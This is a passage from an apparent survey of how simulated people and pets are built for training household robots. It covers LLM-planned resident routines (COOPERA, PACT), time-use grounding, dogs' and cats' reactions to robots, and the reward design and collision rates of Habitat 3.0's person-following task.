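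Wang and colleagues do not attribute the difference to yielding, and two results suggest caution about that explanation. The robot that trained with social-force people did worse than the others even among social-force people, where relying on people to yield should have worked best. The Trajectron++ people also reacted to the robot, yet the robot that trained with them was nearly as safe on the video streets as the one that trained with recordings. So simulated people who react to the robot are not necessarily bad training partners. The problem may be how readily social-force people give way, or how uniformly they move.

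There is less evidence that people who never react make a robot too cautious. In Arena, the robot trained with recorded people ran out of time in 3.8% of episodes and took 46 seconds on average, while the one trained with social-force people never ran out of time and took 43 seconds. But the robot trained with recorded people reached its goal in 81% of episodes, compared with 58% for the other, and it still passed close to people when it had to. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had not become overly cautious. Their streets may have been too open to reveal the problem, since a robot can usually go around somebody on a pavement but not in a 1.20 m corridor.

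Real people are somewhere between these extremes. When 30 volunteers controlled the avatar in Habitat 3.0's chore-sharing task, Puig and colleagues saw them move out of the way to let the robot pass and react to it more than the simulated partners did. The volunteers were at keyboards, though, so a collision could not hurt them or make them spill hot water. None of these simulators uses observations in homes to set the share of simulated people who yield to the robot.

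Speed may matter as much as the avoidance rule. Sacco and colleagues tested their robots in homes with three residents, and between 73% and 81% of episodes ended in a collision. When they halved the residents' speed without changing the avoidance rule, this fell to between 42% and 53%. They describe the slower setting as a stand-in for larger homes, because three people at full speed fill the available floor. But the full speed comes from Habitat 3.0, where it corresponds to 2.5 m/s. Half of that, 1.25 m/s, is close to the average walking speed in Helbing and Molnár's model, so the slower residents are probably more realistic.

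## How simulated residents are given daily routines

An avatar that can walk around a robot and reach for a cup still needs activities to carry out. Researchers first supplied these by having people write out household chores step by step. More recent systems use a language model, which can invent a resident and plan that person's whole day.

### Chores written as programs

Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018), in *VirtualHome*, asked online workers to describe things people do at home, then turn the descriptions into short programs using ready-made blocks like those in the children's programming tool Scratch. The program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit, and watch. The team collected 2,821 programs, averaging 11.6 steps each, and animated the 12 most common actions.

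Five people then checked each of 100 sample programs. They judged 64% complete, while 28% lacked a minor step and 8% lacked an important one, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. The programs also showed that people do the same activity differently. Two programs for watching television shared about 40% of their steps, while two for cleaning shared only 4%.

These programs describe how a person watches television, but not what time of day it happens or what the person did beforehand. That is enough for a scripted partner in a single chore, but a simulated resident needs a routine for the whole day.

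### How COOPERA plans an hour

COOPERA, which Ma and colleagues released in October 2025, uses a language model to plan simulated residents' days. It runs in Habitat 3.0 and generates behaviour with a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a single graphics card.

Each of the ten residents starts as a few lines of invented biography and a made-up conversation from an existing dataset. A language model expands these into a self-introduction that covers the person's job, hobbies, favourite food and ways of coping with stress. It also scores the person from 1 to 5 on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model both judges the traits directly and fills in a 50-question personality test on the person's behalf. The final scores come from a majority vote over five attempts.

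The resident's day runs from 9 am to 9 pm in twelve one-hour slots, and they sleep the rest of the time. At the start of each hour, the model receives the time, a list of rooms, the profile, the trait scores and some memories of earlier hours. It then generates one intention, such as cleaning or exercise. The intention has to suit the person, follow from what they did earlier without repeating it, and take place inside the house.

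A second prompt splits the intention into tasks. The easier version of COOPERA has three tasks, each of which involves moving an object from one place to another. The harder version has five, in which the resident moves freely beside a piece of furniture while holding something the robot should have brought. The robot watches the first task and must work out how to help with the others.

By evening the resident has dozens of past tasks, and language models cope badly with very long inputs. COOPERA therefore gives each memory a score and passes on only the top three intentions and top five tasks:

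*score = 0.95ᵗ × relevance*

Here *t* is the age of the memory, and relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. If *t* is in hours, then at 6 pm a memory from 9 am has a recency of 0.63 and one from 5 pm has a recency of 0.95. The morning memory ranks higher only if it is at least 1.5 times as relevant.

The model then checks its tasks in two rounds, one for conflicts with the resident's profile and earlier activities, and one to make sure that the furniture they need exists in this home. It also names a movement for each task. The avatar walks to the right place and plays a matching clip from the motion collections described earlier.

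COOPERA clears the resident's memory every morning and makes the model's output more random so that the routine varies from day to day. The resident therefore doesn't know that they cleaned the living room yesterday, even though Habitat keeps objects, such as a mug, where they were left overnight.

### Two sample hours

Ma and colleagues give a worked example of a morning hour and an evening hour. These come from different versions of the task, so they may not belong to the same resident, but every resident goes through the same process.

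At 9 am there are no memories yet, so the model uses only the profile, the traits, the time and the rooms. It generates a workout in the living room, split into stretching, squats with dumbbells, jumping jacks, planks and a cool-down. Each exercise has to happen beside a fixed object from the home's inventory, so the resident squats near a picture of a lake and does planks near an iMac. After seeing the stretching, the robot should offer dumbbells, an exercise mat, a towel and a jump rope, which is meant for the jumping jacks even though they don't require one.

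At 6 pm, the model can draw on nine earlier hours of the routine. It proposes a "playful and imaginative dinner preparation in the kitchen", with new recipes. The three tasks are to put a can of tuna on top of the food mixer, and a bottle of mustard and a fork on a desk in the living room.

Few people would prepare dinner like this. The intention sounds realistic, but the tasks seem chosen to use whatever was in the house. The language model has a limited choice of objects, because many of the movable ones come from a set designed for testing robot grippers. The checks are meant to catch illogical tasks, but the same model that writes the tasks also checks them.

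### Telling the residents apart

Ma and colleagues first tested whether their residents were distinct. Each of the ten residents lived for 20 days in each of five homes. The team trained one text classifier on the residents' intentions and another on their tasks, then tested both on days in a home left out of the training data. In two further studies, each with 25 participants, people tried to recognise the residents.

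| Test | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier names the resident from a day's intentions | 99.5% | 10% |
| Classifier names the resident from a day's tasks | 83.0% | 10% |
| Participants pick the day that fits a profile, from three options | 76.4% | 33% |
| Participants match trait descriptions to days | 71.2% | 10%, if they matched all ten at once |

People can see clear differences between the residents. Tasks reveal less about a resident's personality than intentions do, because anyone might drink a glass of water, whatever they are planning. But the language model was given the resident's profile every hour and told to follow it and explain how each choice did so. The tests show that the model followed these instructions. A caricature would pass the tests easily, and probably more easily than a real person, whose activities on a given day may have little to do with their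 personality.

Two other results suggest some exaggeration or noise. The standard deviation of the residents' trait scores is 0.94, while for real people it is usually between 0.7 and 0.9. Ma and colleagues count this as evidence of diversity, but it also means the residents are more extreme than a typical group. The team also had the robot infer each resident's traits from their behaviour. The inferred scores correlated only modestly with the true ones (0.34). When the team compared each resident with the wrong person's scores, the correlation should have been near zero but was −0.50. Ten residents are probably too few for either correlation to be reliable.

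The differences between residents affect how well a robot helps them. The F1 score measures the robot's success from 0 to 1, and falls when the robot misses a chance to help or offers help that nobody needs. After working with one resident in four homes, a robot scored 0.47 with that resident in a fifth home, compared with 0.27 for a robot without that experience. Working with three residents raised the score with a fourth only from 0.26 to 0.34.

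### Six real people

Ma and colleagues tested whether the routines resemble real ones by recruiting six people, who described their personalities and recorded their intentions for five days. The language model then wrote intentions for the same period from each person's profile. The team compared the simulated and real routines using software that rates how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The simulated routines scored 0.81 against those of the person they were based on, compared with 0.55 for routines written without a profile and 0.52 for routines based on someone else's profile.

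A profile therefore helps the model guess what somebody does at home. The comparison does not measure when they do it, because the team removed the times and merged each set of intentions into one paragraph to stop matching time labels from making any two routines look alike. If a real person cooks in the morning and exercises at night, a simulated person who does the opposite could score almost as well as one who gets the times right. A robot that has to choose when to mop the kitchen needs to know when the person cooks.

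The team also tested the robot with the six people's routines. With one person in one home, it scored 0.51 with simulated residents and 0.50 with the recorded routines. When both the person and the home changed, the scores were 0.34 and 0.32. The paired scores are close, but only the hourly intentions came from real people. A language model wrote the tasks, and the robot used another language model from the same family to guess them. When the team gave the robot a model from a different family, its scores fell by 0.02 to 0.08 in every setting. The replacement was also smaller, so either difference could explain the drop.

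The six people also took part in a human-in-the-loop test, in which they controlled the avatar by typing choices from lists of objects and movements. The robot did about as well as before. Ma and colleagues suggest this was partly because the participants went through a whole day in one short session. They described their usual week from memory, which made them more regular than they had been while living it. In the recorded routines, their plans had changed with their mood, the weather or unexpected events.

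### Learning when to ask

In its first few days, COOPERA's robot knows nothing about the resident and can only guess. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the robot ask a question before it acts. The robot can ask what the resident intends to do, which specific help they need, or both, within a daily limit on questions. PACT's residents follow COOPERA's design.

The main version learns by reinforcement learning. If the robot stays silent, it earns 1 when its guess is good enough and −1 when it is not. If it asks, it earns 1 − *c* when the question was necessary and −*c* when it was not, where *c* is the cost of interrupting someone. Suppose the chance that its guess is wrong is *p*. On average, silence earns 1 − 2*p* and a question earns *p* − *c*, so asking is better when:

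*p > (1 + c) / 3*

If the penalty for an interruption is 0.2 points, the robot should ask whenever its guess is more than 40% likely to be wrong. Even with no penalty, the threshold would be 33%, because an unnecessary question loses the point the robot would have earned by guessing correctly without asking.

He and colleagues judge the results with a measure they call clarification utility, which is accuracy divided by the sum of one and the average number of questions per hour. A robot that is right in 60% of hours without asking anything scores 0.60. A robot that asks a question every other hour must be right in 90% of hours to match that score.

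The trained robot often asked many questions at first and fewer as it learned more about the resident. A version that used a language model with two worked examples, and no training in when to ask, was often accurate but asked the most questions. Some of the more cautious versions asked too few and kept acting on poor guesses. Past experience was also less useful when the resident or the home changed from day to day.

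When the robot asks a question during training, the simulator gives it the resident's true intention or the exact tasks, and the robot replaces its guess with the answer. The simulated resident never mishears, is never unsure and never has a change of mind. The simulator also counts every question equally, whether the resident is reading or carrying a pan of hot oil. Asking early and then less often, as the robot learned to do, seems sensible for real homes, but the right number of questions could be quite different.

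PACT's appendix includes a comparison with real people's routines, but it reuses the figures from COOPERA's user studies with six people. PACT presents them as earlier evidence for the method, so the two papers together provide only one validation.

### Recognisable and accurate

A simulated person can be consistent and distinctive but still behave unrealistically. In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026) measured how unrealistic this behaviour was, using two groups of simulated Philadelphia residents. For both groups, a language model planned each resident's day by reasoning about their needs. For the second group, the model also received typical routines for similar people from the American Time Use Survey, in which people record what they did over 24 hours.

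The first group's hour-by-hour activities had an average correlation of 0.53 with the survey. Each decision made sense on its own, but the employed adults spent much of the day on basic needs such as sleeping and eating, and hardly any of them worked. The second group's correlation was 0.91, which overstates how well the method works because the model had already seen survey data of the same kind. A fairer test used an unseen survey of households during a heatwave in July 2024, where the correlations were 0.35 for the first group and 0.84 for the second.

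COOPERA's residents are not based on such data. The Philadelphia result can't be used to judge how inaccurate they are, because the two systems plan differently, but parts of their day are unrealistic by design. They sleep for twelve hours, and every intention has to take place in the house, so a resident with an office job is at home all day on Monday. This gives the robot more time to practise, but it can't learn what to do in a home that is empty during the working day.

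Other researchers take activity times from surveys. In *GenWorld* (2026), a model derived from a language model chooses the activity, and the simulator draws its start time and length from time-use data, because language models on their own tend to produce unrealistic schedules. The simulator has to use the share of people who start an activity at a given time, not the share already doing it. Most people are asleep at 4 am, for example, but very few go to bed then.

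Calibrated simulated residents can come close to national averages for how people spend their day. *CityReal* (2026) simulated 3,000 people in the Tokyo area for two months, and in each age group the share of the day they spent on work, travel, housework and sleep closely matched Japan's 2021 time-use survey.

Matching the average routine is still not enough for a household robot, which has to learn the habits of individual residents. In one town, half the people might always have breakfast at seven and the other half always at eight. In another, everyone might toss a coin each morning to choose between the two times. A survey would give the same result for both towns, but a robot could learn when to have a resident's coffee ready only in the first.

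Simulated routines have had some practical success outside robotics. *AgentSense* (Leng, Thukral and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to invent 18 people and simulated a total of 250 days of their lives in VirtualHome, where virtual sensors recorded their movements and the doors and appliances they used. The researchers gave the model sample schedules based on real routines and told it to avoid times ending in 0 or 5. Software that trained on these records first was better at recognising activities in five real homes, especially when there was little real data. The invented days therefore had something in common with real ones, although the study did not test whether the software could predict the next activity.

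### Residents who respond to help

A routine also has to change when a robot joins in. If the robot has already set the table, the resident can skip that, and if it has put the cereal in the wrong cupboard, the resident has to look for it. In COOPERA, the resident judges the robot's help at the end of the day. But the prompts that plan each hour list only the resident's own past intentions and tasks, so the plan doesn't account for a mess the robot made an hour earlier.

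Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, measured how much this matters. They used three simulated households in VirtualHome, with several weeks of routines based on patterns supplied by online workers. The robot tries to put objects where the resident will want them. Researchers usually test such robots against a fixed record of what the resident did, but Patel and Chernova added two simulated residents who respond to what the robot does. One is scripted. It skips jobs the robot has done and fetches objects from wherever the robot left them, but otherwise keeps to the routine. A language model decides whether the other resident accepts each of the robot's actions, undoes it, or moves the object somewhere more useful.

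The table gives F1 scores for two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, and for Patel and Chernova's own, GAP.

| Method | Fixed record | Scripted resident | Resident who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 |
| GAP | Not reported | 0.452 | 0.388 |

Most of the drop appears even with the scripted resident, who doesn't change their plans. The robot's mistakes alter the home, which leads it to make more mistakes, and it then retrains on days that contain both. With the resident who responds, STREAK created so much extra work that the resident took about 260 actions for every 100 they would have taken alone. A real person would have switched the robot off long before that, but the simulated one could only accept, undo or redirect.

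GAP did better partly because it learns which of its actions the resident undoes and stops repeating them. It saved the resident about 18% of their actions, while a robot with perfect knowledge of the next few minutes would have saved 44%. Nobody has yet checked whether real people respond to a robot's help as this language model does. Patel and Chernova call for studies with real users.

### What the routines leave out

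COOPERA gives a resident one intention for each hour, which the resident carries out step by step without interruptions such as a phone call during exercise. Temporary illness doesn't fit well either. AgentSense's profiles include a person's health, so a retired resident may move more slowly, but that is a permanent trait. In COOPERA, a resident who caught a cold in the afternoon would have forgotten it by the next morning.

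Adding such events to the prompt might not be enough, because language models can underestimate how much people change their routines. In the Philadelphia study, simulated residents with survey data changed their activities during the heatwave only 46% as much as real people did, and those without it only 21% as much. A robot that practised with them would encounter much less disruption than such events cause in real homes.

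HomeLoop includes visitors and medical emergencies, but they follow scripts. COOPERA, PACT and AgentSense each simulate one person per home. Two of the real homes in Leng and colleagues' tests had two residents, and the team treated their overlapping activities as one person's.

Researchers have begun to plan routines for several people at once, mostly without simulating their bodies. In *Simulating the Resident*, Jüttner, Buchmann and colleagues (2026) generated a winter morning for Alice, who works from home, and Bob, who leaves for the office by 8:30. The language model first writes the morning as a story, so that it can account for one person keeping the lights low while the other sleeps, and then extracts a timetable for the lamps, thermostat and other devices. The prompt forbids the words "might", "may" and "if", which makes the timetable easy to extract but leaves little room for the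 residents to be indecisive. Jüttner and colleagues ran a single four-hour example and say they have not established whether such residents can be as irregular, inconsistent or forgetful as real ones.

Simulated family members disagree in two other projects. In *Negotiating Comfort* (2025), they have different personalities and heating preferences and must agree on a temperature. In early trials the model sometimes suggested 1 or 100 degrees, so the researchers gave it a table of sensible values. *PEMAND* (2026) gives each household member a role and a persona and has them discuss a shared decision, while another language model moderates to keep the discussion coherent. Both families exist only as text, so a robot can't yet practise in a kitchen where two people want different things from it.

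## Simulated pets

Pets are almost entirely missing from the virtual homes where robots practise. No research platform appears to let a household robot train around an animal that behaves like a real one. The closest match is *PetGuard* (2026), a hackathon project with a virtual cat, some common household hazards and a virtual copy of Vector, a palm-sized toy robot. The robot watches the cat at night and uses sounds to distract it from danger. The team says the cat mimics real behaviour but does not explain how the cat moves or what its behaviour is based on.

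Game engines offer more animals. *UnrealZoo* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collects 100 virtual worlds with 27 animal characters, including dogs, pigs and elephants, and 19 human ones. Some of the worlds are houses, so a researcher could put a dog in a living room. The dog would behave oddly, though, because a path-finding program sends each animal along the shortest route while an animation plays. Outdoors, the animals keep to the pavement like the simulated pedestrians. The paper's main experiments use none of these animals, and the only four-legged body in them is a robot dog.

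The home simulators have even less support for pets. HomeLoop builds its episodes from a catalogue of furniture, objects, devices, people, hazards and robots, with no category for animals. The several four-legged models in NVIDIA's *Robot Assets*, which lists robots available in Isaac Sim, are machines such as Spot and ANYmal.

Safety research has the same gap. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), a collection of 13,200 video clips for testing and improving robots' safety, deals only with injuries to people. By contrast, ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, covers hazards to domestic animals where relevant, as Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*.

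### Bodies and movement

The parts for a better simulated animal already exist. In 2017, Silvia Zuffi and colleagues introduced SMAL, a body model for four-legged animals that works much like SMPL-X, which is used for Habitat 3.0's avatars. Because live animals rarely hold still for a scanner, the team learned the shapes from scans of 41 toy figurines, including cats, dogs, horses, cows and hippos. SMAL can produce a plausible dog, but its proportions come from toys rather than a survey of real dogs.

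In 2018, He Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on about half an hour of motion capture from a dog. Given a direction and speed, the network generates the next pose from the current one, so the animated dog can turn and change gait without a fixed clip for each movement. In 2020, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a four-legged robot copy recorded dog movements, first in a physics simulation and then in reality. The simulation step could also be used to control a virtual pet, which a robot could then knock off balance by bumping into it.

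Simulating where the dog goes and why requires a behaviour model, which neither method provides. Models made for simulated people are a poor substitute for one made for dogs.

### Why a pet is not a small person

ORCA, the collision-avoidance rule described earlier, gives each party half of the work of avoiding the other. It does this even for a sleeping dog with a preferred velocity of zero, so the dog slides out of the robot's way while still asleep. A robot that trained with such dogs would learn that sleeping dogs move out of its way. A real dog may sleep across a 0.90 m doorway for an hour, and a wheeled robot cannot step over it as the residents can.

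The social force model's pushes could make a cat flee and its attractions could make a dog give chase, but a real animal may switch between fleeing and chasing within seconds. Both models also confine people and pets to the floor, whereas a real cat may be on the worktop the robot is about to wipe.

Pets are also hard to see. The robot in HomeLoop's experiments has a head camera with a 69-degree horizontal field of view and a 1280 by 720 image, which makes its vertical field about 42 degrees. Suppose such a camera is 1.2 m above the floor and points straight ahead. The bottom edge of its view drops by 0.39 m for every metre of distance, so a cat 25 cm tall disappears completely below the picture at:

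*(1.2 − 0.25) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2.4 m*

A standing person stays partly visible at any distance. Tilting the camera down by 30 degrees would keep the cat in view until it was about 0.8 m away, but would cut off everything above about 0.9 m on a person standing two metres away.

Speed makes this worse. A cat bolting at 5 m/s, twice the top speed of Habitat 3.0's avatars, crosses a 1.20 m corridor in about a quarter of a second. Zhong and colleagues tested a simulated tracker that had to keep a moving target in view. It succeeded in 92% of episodes at 30 images per second, but in only 34% at three. A robot running a large, slow model could miss the cat's whole dash.

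A language model could plan a cat's day much as COOPERA plans a person's, but the result would be hard to check because cats have no equivalent of people's time-use surveys. The simulated hours would also need to change. *PetGuard* notes that cats are most active at dawn and dusk, but COOPERA simulates only 9 am to 9 pm, which leaves out dawn.

### How dogs and cats react to robots

A pet behaviour model could draw on observations of real animals, few of which were made in homes. *Exploring Dogs' Reactions when Encountering Delivery Robots in Urban Environment* (Väätäjä, Tapio and Häkkilä, 2023) reports a survey of the owners of 212 dogs that had met delivery robots on the street. On the first meeting, 61% of the dogs were neutral, 8% avoided the robot and 9% were hostile. About 40% of the dogs that reacted badly did not improve later. These figures could be used to decide how many simulated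 dogs have each temperament, but they come from owners' reports, and owners whose dogs had a bad experience may have been more likely to respond.

Guide dogs reacted more calmly in a trial reported by the World Economic Forum (2019), in which they met Starship's delivery robots during their usual outings. None reacted badly, and most stopped and waited for the robot to approach. Guide dogs learn to stay calm around obstacles, so they are a poor model for the average pet.

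*Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare* (Zhang and Smith, 2026) contains the most detailed observations of a dog meeting a moving robot at home. The researchers drove a 25 cm long wheeled robot at 30 cm/s past an 11-month-old shepherd mix that was already afraid of delivery robots. When the robot first moved, the dog retreated at a distance of about 96 cm. In the next two sessions she became alert at about 60 cm, which the researchers used as her alert distance.

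Zhang and Smith wanted to find out whether the robot should pass in a straight line or curve away from her. They expected the curve to be less stressful because dogs use curved approaches with one another to reduce tension. But their robot could not steer while moving, so it had to stop, turn on the spot and set off again. Its "curve" consisted of three straight segments of 31 cm.

| Trial | Robot's path | The dog's reaction | Time until she took a treat |
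|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight | Stared and froze for about 1 second, retreated for 3, then approached from behind | 30 seconds |
| 2 | Curved | Stared for 2 seconds, froze for 3, fled for 5 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | Straight | Stared for 5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 4 | Curved | Stared for 4 seconds, froze for 2, retreated for 2 | 22 seconds |
| 5 | Straight | Stared for 1 second | Immediately |
| 6 | Curved | Stared for less than 1 second | Immediately |

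The curved path was more stressful for the dog in the first two pairs of trials, even though it came second each time, when the dog was more practised. Zhang and Smith suspect that the stopping and turning made the robot unpredictable. They also note that the curved trials lasted longer, about 15.6 seconds compared with 13.3. The experiment used only one dog and an observer taking notes live, so it can't show whether a smooth curve would help. But it suggests that a planner should not approximate a curve with a series of stops near a nervous dog.

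For a simulated dog, the sequence of reactions may be more useful than the comparison. A simple behaviour model could have the dog notice the robot at a certain distance, freeze, then retreat or investigate, with weaker reactions after each harmless encounter. None of the simulated people described so far get used to the robot in this way. A robot would need to practise with dogs that react as in trial 1 and dogs that react as in trial 5, because a dog in a real home will not be used to a new robot at first.

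The 60 cm figure would not transfer directly to a larger or faster robot. At 30 cm/s the dog had two seconds between noticing the robot and contact, but at Habitat 3.0's top speed of 2.5 m/s she would have a quarter of a second. Zhang and Smith also cite two sources of evidence that dogs react differently when a moving object seems to have a goal or respond to them. *What Are You or Who Are You?* (Gergely, Petró and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which dogs tried to get food they could not reach, with either a robot that moved mechanically or one that responded to them. The other source is later work by the same group. Zhang and Smith suggest that a robot could predict a dog's behaviour as it moves, citing Kiana Ehsani and colleagues (2018), who predicted a dog's movements from visual and motion-sensor data.

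Cats have had longer sessions with a robot, but that robot could not move around the room. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) describes Cat Royale, an art project in which a robot arm offered toys and treats to three cats for six hours a day over twelve days. A specialist rated each cat's stress on a seven-point scale every 15 minutes, which would give nearly 900 ratings over the 72 hours. After each of more than 500 activities, the team also scored how keenly each cat had played.

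The cats typically came down from their high perches to play for several minutes at a time, and the team never had to remove one because of stress or injury. However, the designers had given the cats plenty of places to retreat to and chosen a light arm that reached only 0.76 m and moved only while a human operator held down a switch. The ratings could help model when a cat approaches a toy, but not how it reacts when a robot drives towards it down a hallway. *Tools for the Approach of Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, a veterinary review, reports that loud noises and quick movements can stress cats and make them hide more. A modeller could use this finding to decide which robot behaviours should make a simulated cat hide more, but not to set the distances or speeds involved.

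### What manufacturers have tested

Robot vacuum makers have had to deal with pets for years, and some of their best-documented work concerns pet waste. According to Apartment Therapy's *Good News*, iRobot first tried to detect the waste with pressure and odour sensors. When those failed, the company trained an image-recognition system on photographs of real waste, some of it from employees' pets, and of Play-Doh models. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, put the number of models at "many, many thousands", according to Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop*.

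The physical props worked well. In a test by the review site RTINGS, *iRobot Roomba i8+ vs Roomba j7+*, the resulting j7+ always avoided pet waste, although it avoided obstacles in general 93% of the time on bare floors and only 58% on carpet. But a static model is a good substitute for waste because waste doesn't move. A stuffed dog could teach a vacuum to recognise a dog, but not to predict what it will do next.

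Roborock says that two of its vacuums recognise animals, stop the main brush and move aside, but its account, published by the Australian news agency AAP, includes no test results. Another manufacturer, ECOVACS, advises owners in *How to Introduce Your Dog to a Robot Vacuum?* to switch the machine on at a distance from the dog, give the dog treats and gradually reduce the distance between them. The company also warns, in *Why Dogs Are Scared of Vacuums*, that some dogs chase the machine, lunge at it or try to herd it. These behaviours would be valuable to simulate, but ECOVACS gives no figures for how common they are.

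### A person-following robot meets a cat

There seems to be no published test of how a robot trained only to follow people would behave around a cat, so what follows is inference. Suppose the robot has a depth camera and a person detector, which locates visible people and nothing else. It is following a resident along a 1.20 m corridor when the resident steps over a sleeping cat.

The person detector reports only the resident. The depth camera picks up a low shape on the floor, but the only low shapes the robot encountered in training were furniture and other household objects, so it will probably steer around the cat as it would around a footstool. If the cat takes up 40 cm beside one wall, it leaves 80 cm for a robot 50 cm wide. A robot passing midway between the cat and the other wall comes within 15 cm of the cat. If the cat is in the middle, the 40 cm on either side is too narrow for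 the robot. It may look for another route or keep trying to get through, but its training gave it no reason to expect the obstacle to move away.

As the robot approaches, the cat may drop out of the camera's view. A policy without memory would then have no sign of the cat and might keep following the resident. A policy with memory could retain a record of a shape on the floor, but might act as if the shape had not moved. If the cat woke and bolted across the robot's path, the robot would encounter something that was absent from its training, a moving object that the person detector did not report. It might brake, swerve or do nothing.

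If the detector reported cats as people, the robot would keep a safer distance from them, but it might also follow the cat instead of the resident. If it had learned that people usually move out of doorways, it could wait a long time for a sleeping cat to move. A separate label for animals would stop the robot from confusing the cat with the resident, but the robot would still need practice to learn how to respond to that label.

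An emergency stop that reacts to any nearby object could prevent some collisions without recognising the cat. It would have to detect low objects close to the robot's base, and stopping is not always enough. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog. The robot must not spill the drink on either, but they warn that the rule its designers implement "may omit the dog". The robot could then brake in time to avoid hitting the dog but still scald it with the drink.

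## Training a robot to follow people and keep its distance

A robot told to "follow Alex and help with the dishes" has to find Alex, then stay close without getting in the way. Puig and colleagues made this one of Habitat 3.0's two main training tasks. In a related test built by other researchers, the robot has to get past people on its way somewhere else. Robots typically hit the person they are following in about half of episodes or more, and most robots that have to get past people hit someone in roughly a third to a half.

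### Finding a person and staying close

In the person-following task, the simulated Spot starts in an unfamiliar home and has to find a person, then stay between 1 and 2 m away while facing them. The person walks from one random point to the next and ignores the robot. In tests, the robot starts at least 5 m from the person, and each episode lasts up to 1,500 steps but ends at once if the two collide. Puig and colleagues used 37 homes for training, 12 for validation and 10 for the final test.

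The robot has a depth camera on its arm, a detector that reports only whether a person is in view, and a position signal that always gives the person's distance and direction, even through walls. It has no map. The position signal is privileged information, which the simulator can supply but a real robot could not normally get unless the resident wore a tracking device. The policy uses these inputs and its memory of earlier steps to choose a driving speed, forwards or backwards, and a turning speed.

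### What the robot earns at each step

The reward for one step is:

*10 on success + distance term + 3 × facing term − 0.1*

The distance term depends on *d*, the length of the shortest walkable route between the robot and the person, so someone on the other side of a wall does not count as close.

| Distance *d* after the step | Distance term |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 m | The increase in *d* since the last step |
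| More than 1 m, up to 2 m | 2 |
| More than 2 m | The decrease in *d* since the last step |

The facing term is the cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the person. It is 1 when the robot faces the person, 0 when it is side-on and −1 when it faces directly away. The term is zero when the robot is more than 3 m from the person. The robot gets the success bonus after spending at least 400 steps between 1 and 2 m from the person while pointing within 60 degrees of them.

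Some examples, leaving out the bonus:

| What the robot does | Distance | 3 × facing | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches from 5.1 to 5.0 m | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Faces the person squarely at 1.5 m | 2 | 3 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| Turns its back on the person at 1.5 m | 2 | −3 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Backs away from 0.7 to 0.8 m, facing them | 0.1 | 3 | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| Stands still at 0.7 m, facing them | 0 | 3 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
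| Moves in from 0.8 to 0.7 m, facing them | −0.1 | 3 | −0.1 | 2.8 |

A robot that is too close still earns about 3 points a step for facing the person, and backing away earns only 0.2 points more than moving closer. The main incentive to back away is that the robot can earn 4.9 points a step once it is more than a metre away again.

The formula has no penalty for a collision, but a collision ends the episode, so the robot loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. If the training algorithm values each future step 1% less than the one before, which is a common setting, a robot that would otherwise follow perfectly for a long time loses up to 4.9 ÷ 0.01 = 490 points. The loss shrinks as the episode runs out, and a robot that collides on the last step loses no points. A robot that is already losing points, such as one with its back to the person, would even score higher by colliding. The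 chore-sharing task, by contrast, also deducts 5 points for a collision.

### Half of the episodes end in a collision

Training took about 200 million steps. Puig and colleagues then measured how often the robot found the person, how directly it got there, how much of the remaining time it spent following, and how often it hit them. The following rate is:

*F = w / max(E − l, w)*

Here *w* is the number of steps the robot spends in the band while facing the person, *E* is the maximum length of the episode, and *l* is the number of steps that a robot with perfect knowledge would need to find the person. If *l* is 200, such a robot could follow for 1,300 steps. A robot that follows for 572 steps scores 0.44. It might get that score by following perfectly until a collision at step 772, or by repeatedly losing and finding the person throughout the episode without hitting them.

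The team compared the trained robot with a scripted expert that has a map and always knows where the person is. The expert takes the shortest route to the person when more than 1.5 m away and backs off when closer. The team also trained versions of the robot with one sensor removed or replaced.

| Robot | Found the person | Directness (1 is best) | Following rate | Episodes ending in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
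| Scripted expert | 100% | 0.97 | 0.51 | 52% |
| Trained, all sensors | 97% | 0.65 | 0.44 | 51% |
| No position signal | 76% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 48% |
| No person detector | 98% | 0.68 | 0.37 | 64% |
| No depth camera | 94% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 71% |
| Colour camera instead of depth | 96% | 0.61 | 0.38 | 55% |

The trained robot nearly always found the person, and its average distance from them afterwards was 1.70 m, well inside the band. It backed up in narrow spaces, which nobody programmed it to do, and in one example it made room with a three-point turn. However, it still hit the person in 51% of episodes.

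Better knowledge of the person's position would probably not prevent these collisions on its own, since the expert has perfect knowledge and collides just as often. The task itself is hard. The person can walk at 2.5 m/s and never swerves, so someone who turns round 1.5 m from the robot can reach it in 0.6 seconds. The robot can reverse just as fast, but its depth camera covers only 55 degrees, so it is likely to back into a room it cannot see. It also has to stay within 2 m of the person for up to 1,500 steps, and a single mistake is enough to count as a collision.

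Puig and colleagues also measured how often the robot backed away or yielded when the person was near. The rate was 0.19 for the trained robot and 0.24 for the expert. This is weak evidence of considerate behaviour, because any movement slower than 0.1 m/s within 1.5 m of the person can count as yielding. The robot without a depth camera scored 0.15, not much lower, even though it collided in 71% of episodes.

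### What each sensor contributes

The position signal matters most for finding people. Without it, the robot either wandered about or turned on the spot until somebody came into view, and it often lost the person when they went into another room. Its collision rate was slightly lower, at 48%, but only because it spent less time near people. If every collision happened after the robot had found the person, it hit 63% of the people it found (0.48 ÷ 0.76), compared with 53% for the robot with all its sensors.

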